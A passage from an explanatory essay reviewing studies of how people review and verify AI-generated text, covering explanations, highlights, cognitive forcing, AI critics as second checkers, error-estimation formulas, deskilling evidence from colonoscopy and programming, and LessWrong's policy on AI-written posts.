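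Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make better decisions only if they help them verify the AI's answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the list fits their theory but doesn't really test it.

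They also give examples of evidence that does or doesn't settle a question. A sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. A few highlighted words of praise are not enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated the ending. A path to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but people would need to see the shortest path to each of three exits to know which is closest.

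The missing caveat in the tutoring summary poses the same difficulty, because no sentence in the summary would link to it. Fok and Weld believe that most real decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. In other cases the evidence exists but the interface hides it, and Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that this can make a reviewer appear ineffective.

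### Explanations and highlights

Explanations that people can't easily check may lead them to accept more wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that most influenced the AI changed this to 88%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 people per group.

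The average was stable because people did somewhat better with the explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers found a similar pattern with questions from a law school admission test, where an expert had written a short argument for each answer. Lack of motivation probably wasn't the cause, at least for the beer reviews. People earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

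Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the evidence itself. They asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with its reasons, or some combination.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
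|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and reasons | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who checked claims with ChatGPT's verdict took one minute per claim, while people who used the passages took two and a half. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (74% and 73%). But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its verdict did worse than people who saw only the claim. People who rejected a wrong verdict had most often noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself. Few could have noticed a wrong verdict when the reasons for it were consistent, because they had nothing to compare it with.

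Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people shown both arguments would be right on about 69% overall, less than with the verdict alone. Showing both arguments may still be better where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Each group had only 16 people, and the experiment used a model from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from this how many of those mistakes readers would accept.

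Another kind of aid marks words that may be wrong and leaves the editor to decide. *QE4PE*, the study of translators mentioned earlier, tested this by planting 13 critical errors in machine translations, such as swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and a missing negation. Of the study's 42 professional translators, 24 took part in this comparison, six for each kind of highlight and six without any.

| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
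|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| Edits by earlier translators | 65% | 63% |
| The translation model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| A separate error-detection model | 62% | 60% |

The study reports the gain as 16–20%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected over a third more planted errors than those without. This is one of the clearest improvements in any experiment on text, although it is based on 13 errors and a few translators in each group.

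Translators left in 40% of planted errors even when every one was highlighted. One reason may be that the highlights were often false alarms. These highlights covered 16% to 20% of the text, and the translators changed only about a quarter or less of what was highlighted. Some translators said they came to ignore the highlights, and one called them "more of an eye distraction".

Highlights may also draw attention away from the rest of the text. In one sentence, the researchers had added information that was not in the original. All six translators without highlights corrected it. The separate error-detection model didn't mark it in either target language, and only three of the six translators who used that model's highlights corrected it. This is a very small sample, but in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study, students with an aid that failed to report events also missed far more of them than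 students without an aid.

Most of the translators said the highlights did not influence their editing or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The records suggest they were mistaken. With highlights, translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. But highlights made little difference to overall ratings of the translations, so the translators had few signs of any benefit. If a company had asked its users whether to keep such a tool, it would probably have dropped it.

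### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who form their own opinion first can compare it with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of several kinds of cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

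In one study, people chose an ingredient to remove, with advice from an AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Three other groups had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in these three groups agreed with it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 64% and 8% for those who saw the advice immediately.

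That is a large improvement, but people without any AI found the right ingredient in the same meals 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. It also didn't raise accuracy across all the meals, because people followed the AI less when it was right too. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

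People found the forcing designs more complex. They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.78), though this difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. If designers choose the version users prefer, those users may therefore catch fewer errors.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 doctors that found no benefit from diagnosing written cases before seeing an AI's opinion. Doctors who diagnosed first scored 82%, and those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who diagnosed first scored 8.9 percentage points lower, a statistically reliable difference.

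However, the AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in its advice. Their trial shows that people can be too slow to accept good advice after making their own judgment first. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows that forcing people to think can help when the advice is bad. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

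Doctors have also tried cognitive forcing without AI, usually through checklists or training meant to make them reconsider a first impression. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which prompted doctors to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors who used it solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, and those who did not solved 3.1. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and thought it made them more careful.

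About three-quarters of the people who started that trial dropped out or gave unusable answers. The remaining 76 were fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Other results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that Sherbino found training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, while Jenkins found that training in cognitive errors and how to avoid them helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children. A general reminder to reconsider may not help someone much if they lack the relevant fact or have no new evidence.

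For a summary, judging first could mean looking through the report and listing the points that matter before reading the AI's version. The caveat might then be on the manager's list. Do and colleagues suggested something similar for people who describe videos, but none of these experiments tested it on summaries. Making the list would also take some of the time the manager had hoped to save.

### Experience of failure, accountability and pay

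Telling people that a system makes mistakes has less effect than letting them see some. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all 24 participants that a diagnostic aid could fail, but let only half of them see it give wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the necessary readings before accepting a diagnosis.

After the training, participants still didn't check everything, and some still followed a false diagnosis. Those who did had generally checked less beforehand. The experiment was small and took place soon after the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit may fade quickly, judging by the programmers who seemed to relax after a single good result. An employer could keep planting a few errors in drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, as long as someone removed every planted error before the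 documents went out.

Accountability can also make people check more. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their simulated flight task again and found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. An employer who mainly holds people accountable for how many documents they finish could not expect the same effect.

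Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of pay in their largest mazes. The 114 participants could earn one cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher, which agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding that pay and immediate feedback made people reject more faulty answers. But the highlighted path reduced over-reliance more than the fiftyfold increase in pay did. If a check is hard, making it easier may therefore catch more errors than paying people more to do it.

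Higher stakes also can't help people who have no way to find the error. A manager who would lose their job over a wrong figure will probably open the report if they can, but without access to it they can only reread the summary.

### When a correction takes extra work

Reviewers may overlook an error because reporting it would mean more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to mark wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions.

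This makes sense if how hard people look for errors depends partly on how much work they would have to do after finding one. Someone who suspects that the 2019 paper doesn't exist may have to find a real one to replace it, or rewrite the paragraph that depends on it. Approving the sentence avoids that work, and nobody may ever notice the error. Even an honest reviewer can be tempted to assume the draft is right when they aren't sure.

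Employers could reduce this temptation by letting reviewers flag an error and pass it to someone else, or back to the language model, for repair, though someone would then have to check the repair. The experiment also measured people's attitudes, which predicted performance better than anything else. People who were skeptical of AI detected errors more reliably, while those who favored automation relied on it too much. The researchers assigned the correction requirement at random but could not do the same with attitudes, so this doesn't show that making reviewers more skeptical would help them find more errors.

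### Pace and procedure

Software engineers separated finding errors from fixing them long before language models existed. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection procedure in which a small team reviews a design or a program. Each member studies the material alone, and then they go through it together under a moderator. The meeting is only for finding errors. The author fixes them afterwards, and the moderator confirms that they have been fixed.

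Fagan also recommended limits on how fast a team should review, and later evidence supports them. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analyzed reviews by programmers who were learning a strict personal method of working. Programmers who reviewed no more than 200 lines an hour, or at least 18 seconds per line, found more than half of the defects in their code. Those who went faster found a smaller share, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability.

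These programmers reviewed their own code and chose their own speed, so other habits may explain some of the difference. There is also no good reason to apply the same limit to prose, where a ten-word sentence containing a figure may take longer to check than a whole paragraph of greetings. For text, it would be more useful to base the time on the number of claims to look up. Going slowly doesn't help if the reader never opens the source. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who took longer were hardly more accurate.

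What reviewers look for may matter more than how long they look. In a 1995 experiment, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students inspect software requirements, which are mostly prose. Some students used no set method, others used a general checklist, and others followed a procedure for finding one class of faults. The students with procedures found more faults overall. They were better at finding the faults their procedure was meant for and no worse at finding others. Students with a general checklist did no better than students with no set method.

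That result is consistent with the example of the programmers who missed hidden defects in an agent's code because their checks were too general. For the tutoring summary, "check the facts" is a general instruction. Under a specific procedure, the manager would find each figure in the report's tables, look up each cited work in a catalogue, and read the section on limitations to see which points the summary leaves out. Only the last step is likely to catch the missing caveat, because it starts from the report rather than the summary.

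People who read carefully also seem to catch more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a study in which 77 people answered a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who resisted the misinformation read the task carefully and went through the material in detail. Those who relied on the model too much often skipped this careful reading and pasted in whole paragraphs, and some accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. Participants chose how to work, so we can't tell whether careful reading would have protected the others.

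Porter and colleagues also found that when inspection teams of three met, they caught some new faults but failed to record about as many that a member had already found alone. Collecting the reviewers' separate lists can keep the errors each person found without a meeting.

### A second checker

An AI system can act as a second reviewer. In the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique computer code, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with errors that a language model had made naturally, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

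The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. This is a good use of their time if they can quickly confirm whether a reported bug is real, as Leike argued.

The wording of a request can affect how many errors a review catches. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT the results of an organic chemistry experiment, in some cases with a planted fault. When Lavinda asked it only to evaluate the results, ChatGPT caught three of five faults. It caught the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what.

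But ChatGPT also raised unfounded doubts about the version that had no fault. In one of the two cases it had first missed, it identified the unit error but then made a mistake in the corrected calculation. Six conversations are too few to give a reliable catch rate, and stronger models may do better. Still, a user who always tells the checker that something is wrong can expect more false alarms and will have to check its corrections.

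A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for a doctor and an AI system diagnosing the same cases. The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5%, or about 0.7% of cases. Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, roughly twice as many.

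The AI is still useful in this example. The doctor is wrong in 9.5 of every hundred cases, and the AI is right in 8.0 of those, so it could help with up to 84% of the doctor's errors. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be 92.5%. But in another 6 of every hundred cases, the AI is wrong where the doctor would have been right, and the doctor may not know whose answer to trust. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second doctor who judges the case independently.

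Checkers often fail on the same cases because some cases are hard for everyone. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written versions of one program. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same tests much more often than if their failures had been unrelated. Lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. A person and a model may still be a better pair than two models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases in which the models' errors were more like each other's than like people's.

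Two checkers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyze each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but doctors who judged first included their own answers when they pasted in the case. In a later analysis of 58 cases, when the AI answered second, its list included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. An AI reviewer should therefore see the draft and its sources, but not the first reviewer's verdict or which passages that reviewer has approved.

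It is hard to prove that two checkers are independent. With the error rates in Amoei and colleagues' example, two checkers whose errors were unrelated would pass their independence test only 3% of the time in an audit of 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time in an audit of 20,000. Most offices could never run a test that large on their own documents, but they can look at which planted errors each reviewer misses and avoid pairing reviewers who keep missing the same kind.

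### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Pólya's formula, which estimates how many errors two independent reviewers both missed, can also be written to give the total number of errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long report and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors in the report, the 10 they found are half of the total, so the report had about 20:

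estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors ÷ errors in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

An estimate from so few errors is very uncertain. If the reviewers had found only 5 errors in common, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 remaining. With 7 in common, it would be about 17, with 2 remaining.

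More reviews or longer documents reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct for shared blind spots. Suppose the report also had ten wrong figures that neither reviewer compared with the source. The reviewers would still find the same 12 and 10 errors, and the formula would still estimate a total of 20, but the true total would be 30, so 14 errors would remain instead of 4.

The estimate is also too low if some errors are merely harder for both reviewers to find. Suppose a text has 100 errors and each reviewer misses 40. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss 16 of the same errors. If the same errors tend to be hard for both, they might miss 32 of the same errors. Together they would then find 68 errors, including 52 that both would find. The estimated total would be 60 × 60 ÷ 52, or about 69, which suggests that one error remains when there are 32. Reviewers who are more alike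 find more of the same errors, which makes their work look more complete.

If reviewers specialize, the formula instead gives a total that is too high, because a reviewer who checks mainly figures and one who checks mainly citations will find few of the same errors. Dividing the work this way is often the better way to find errors, as Porter and colleagues found with students, but it makes this estimate useless. A team that divides the work could still estimate the total by planting errors of each kind and calculating a separate catch rate for each. If the reviewer who checks figures finds 8 of 10 planted wrong figures and 12 real ones, the text probably had about 15 real wrong figures, provided the planted ones were as hard to find as the real ones.

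## Is checking a separate skill, and can it be lost?

Writing well helps people check a text, but it doesn't guarantee that they'll do it well. In 1980 the writing researcher Nancy Sommers compared 20 first-year college students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays, revised each essay twice, and suggested changes to an essay by someone they didn't know. The last task is closer to checking a language model's draft.

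The students mostly thought of revising as finding better words. They cut repetitions and swapped words, but few had a method for revising a whole essay. The experienced writers looked for the shape of the argument and thought about how a reader would respond to it, and mostly left wording for later. A manager who revised the tutoring summary as the students did would correct "pupls" and perhaps improve a few phrases. One who worked like the experienced writers might ask what the school board has to decide, and then notice that the summary doesn't explain how the schools came to take part.

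Sommers described how people revised but didn't measure what share of errors they caught, so her study doesn't show that experienced writers find more false statements. Skill at producing text may not help much in finding them. Professional translators left more faulty passages unchanged in machine translations than experts in language technology did, probably because the experts knew the subject better. This fits O'Brien's impression that some good translators revise badly.

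Education researchers study a broader version of this skill, which they call "evaluative judgement". Joanna Tai and colleagues defined it in 2018 as the ability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and other people's. It involves knowing what good work looks like and applying that knowledge to a particular piece. They recommended that students practise it by assessing their own work, reviewing other students' work and discussing examples of different quality. In 2024 Margaret Bearman and colleagues extended the idea to AI and argued that students should learn to judge both what a model produces and how they work with it. Both papers make a case for teaching the skill, but neither measures how many more errors students catch afterwards.

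### What a good checker needs

Checking AI text draws on at least three things that people can learn separately: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how language models fail, and the habit of deciding what to look for before reading.

Knowledge of the subject probably matters most for catching errors of fact. Experts are less prone to the Moses illusion in their own fields, and advanced programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners did. But this knowledge takes the longest to acquire, and an employer can't teach it in a day.

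Courses on AI usually teach how models fail. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University on using AI to review research literature. Students had to be able to explain and defend every claim they submitted, whether or not AI had helped to write it. In surveys before and after the course, their confidence in spotting things a model had made up rose by 1.45 standard deviations, a very large increase.

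However, confidence is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. Most of the programmers who failed to fix a hidden defect were confident in their code, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model gave them faulty advice. There is better evidence for letting people experience failures during training, which made them check more in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.

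People who know how a tool fails can at least decide where to spend their time checking. Gogovi advises checking every reference that a chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the facts that a research tool extracts from papers it has access to. Checking a quarter of the facts is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is reliable, but it can easily miss a particular error. If two of 40 extracted facts are wrong, a random check of ten will miss both about 56% of the time.

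Setting a goal before reading seems to be the quickest habit to teach. In 1991 David Wallace and John Hayes gave first-year students eight minutes of instruction in revising a text as a whole. These students made more large-scale changes than students who had not been taught this, and judges rated their revisions higher. A follow-up in 1996 found that the same instruction did not help weaker writers, who may have known what to aim for but not how to do it. The judges rated quality and did not count errors, but in Porter and colleagues' experiment, inspectors found more faults when they had a procedure for finding a particular kind.

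Karen Feigh is therefore partly right that supervising takes different skills from creating. A good writer can lack any of the three. But writing about the subject also requires the first, and people acquire much of it by doing the work themselves.

### Learning less when AI does the work

If people learn to check work by producing it themselves, those who leave that to AI may never become good at checking. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

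The quiz tested whether programmers understood the ideas behind the library, could read code and could find errors in it. Those who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the others scored 65% to 67% (the published figures differ). According to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, the AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

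The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, which are the closest to checking AI code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Writing the code also gave them practice in checking it. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they used it.

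| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
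| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who had the AI check their work scored lowest and took longest. The two people with the highest scores also let the AI write the code, but then made sure they understood it. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about work. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would have remembered a month later, or how much the AI group would have caught up with more practice. And because participants had first seen the library only an hour earlier, a low score means they failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one.

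Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in essays. They randomly assigned 117 university students to improve an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analysis tools, or with no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved the most, but these students did not gain significantly more knowledge of the subject than the others or apply it significantly better to a new problem. Fan and colleagues warned that students may leave the planning and monitoring of their work to the AI, which they called "metacognitive laziness".

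The groups' knowledge gains were similar, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT made these students learn less. It does show that students can write a better essay without learning more about the topic. One session may be too short for differences in knowledge to appear, and the students were not asked to find errors in what ChatGPT wrote.

### Do experts get worse?

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose the skills they no longer practised. The most widely reported test of this with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen, much as highlights mark doubtful words in a translation.

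Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

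The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors did not become measurably worse at finding advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. The comparison was not randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI.

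Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging nearly 28 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than on AI-free days but less than before the software arrived. If the software helps, we would expect a higher rate than before, so this suggests that something else also affected the results. The doctors may have watched less carefully even with the AI on, or the patients and workload may have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The difference from the earlier rate could also be chance.

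A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it, and counted patients with at least one polyp (growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

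| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors in Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors in Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors in Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was still somewhat higher than at the start, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but their results are also evidence against the hope that doctors would learn from the software's markings.

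Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, it would be a change in how closely people look, similar to complacency, rather than a loss of ability.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, however. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Two more years of experience may also have hidden a loss among the beginners. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but it has the same problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

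None of these studies tested people who check text. The doctors also kept doing colonoscopies throughout, with or without AI, and decided for themselves what to remove. A person who stops writing reports and only approves them gives up much more of the original work, so they could lose more skill. The loss could also take longer to notice, since nobody routinely counts the errors left in office documents.

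### Learning by checking

People can learn from checking text if they do it closely enough. In 2009 Kristi Lundstrom and Wendy Baker divided 91 students who were learning to write in English into two groups. For a semester, one group practised reviewing other people's essays but received no reviews from classmates, while the other practised using reviews to revise but didn't write any. The reviewers improved their own writing more, with somewhat larger gains in areas such as organization than in grammar.

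This suggests that people can learn to write better by judging texts they did not write. But these students had to say what was wrong with an essay and how to improve it, and their teachers trained them to do so. Someone who glances at an AI draft and approves it gets none of that practice. Similarly, the two programmers with the highest quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment asked questions until they understood the code, rather than just approving it.

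People also need to find out what they missed. The programmers who checked an agent's code found more hidden defects after the researchers showed them how well their earlier solutions had done. Doctors using colonoscopy software see what it marks, but they may never learn about a growth that both they and the software missed. Most office workers are worse off, because they seldom learn which errors they let through. An employer who wants checking to build skill could occasionally show people their mistakes and have them explain their corrections.

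Reviewing may still be a poor substitute for writing. Lundstrom and Baker compared it with using feedback, not with spending the same time on writing, and all of their students were in writing classes anyway. Their study also lasted only a semester, so it doesn't show what happens to people who stop writing for years.

### Which part of writing to delegate

Loss of skill may depend less on whether people use AI than on what they use it for. Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, argues this about researchers in *Writing Is Not Thinking*. Fourie divides writing into seven tasks, which include making a vague idea explicit, producing alternative versions, finding faults, and putting settled content into grammatical sentences. Researchers can often safely delegate the last of these, but they should make vague ideas explicit themselves, at least when they are still learning or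 the question is still open, because doing so is how they discover what they think.

Fourie gives the example of a historian with a document that doesn't fit the usual explanation. If the historian asks a model for a draft first, it will probably return a clear version of the usual explanation, and the historian will then spend the time improving that draft instead of working out a new account. By contrast, a researcher who knows what the evidence shows, but takes three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one, loses little by delegating the wording.

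In Fourie's model, judgement is a stock that authors build up through practice, so delegating the wrong task can improve a text now but leave the author less able to judge texts later. Fourie recommends that authors write their own account first and then use AI for the language. For the tutoring summary, the manager would note the report's main findings and warnings and let the model turn the notes into prose. This would also make checking easier, because the manager could compare the prose with the notes.

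One objection is that wording and judging are not fully separate tasks. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that writers discover the details of an argument, and often a flaw in its foundations, only by writing it out. If so, someone who delegates "only the wording" also loses a chance to find the flaw. Fourie concedes that writing forms ideas and that the model works best where wording and judging have little effect on each other, as in a description of a standard method.

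The evidence for the theory is also incomplete. Fourie points to education experiments in which students did better work with AI but were less capable without it. Fourie also predicts that scholars who begin with an AI draft will stick too closely to its framing, but says this is untested. The experiment with video descriptions found something similar among beginners. If reviewing other people's essays improves one's own writing, people can build judgement in ways other than drafting, so the harm may also depend on how closely they read the model's output.

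### A minimum time for checking

Few organizations have said how long people should spend on AI text. LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, had a policy that did so by March 2025. It said established users who wrote with AI should spend a "minimum of 1 minute per 50 words", which the moderators thought was enough to read the text several times and make significant edits. Users also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. New users could not post AI text.

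LessWrong's rate of 50 words a minute is slow for reading. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Brysbaert also discusses the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who gave lower speeds of 200 words a minute for reading to learn and 138 for reading to memorize. Even the speed for memorizing is nearly three times LessWrong's rate.

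| Activity | Words per minute | Time for a 300-word summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 238 | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| Reading to memorize, according to Carver | 138 | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| LessWrong's minimum for AI text | 50 | 6 minutes |
| Writing the summary in an hour | 5 | 60 minutes |

The policy's six minutes was therefore almost five times as long as a single reading, but only a tenth of the time the manager might need to write the summary. That is enough time to read it closely and fix the wording, but probably not to check the facts. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people took two and a half minutes to judge one claim with the relevant Wikipedia passages in front of them, so at that pace they could check only two claims in six minutes. A rule based on word count also sets the same time for a page of opinions as for a page of statistics.

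LessWrong has since replaced the rule. The moderators said they had enforced the old policy inconsistently, and that its ban on the typical style of AI text had in practice amounted to a ban on using AI to write. Under the new rule, spending time editing a model's text no longer makes it the author's own. Authors must put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block, even if they have edited it themselves. Text that a model only lightly edited doesn't need a label. The site also uses software to detect unlabelled AI text.

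LessWrong's moderators made the change mainly so that readers could assume a post expresses what its author believes, not because of factual errors. An author who is asked to defend a sentence may reread it and find that they aren't confident in it. In the discussion of the new policy, one participant suggested that authors could declare that they stood behind a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they did.

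Another participant described making this kind of mistake. He had dictated most of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and edited the results. At first he noticed no loss of quality. When he reread the posts later, he found them "basically useless" and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. He mostly blamed not Claude but his dictation, which had left out too much. He had missed the problem because he read the posts as someone who already understood the subject, and they were for people who didn't.
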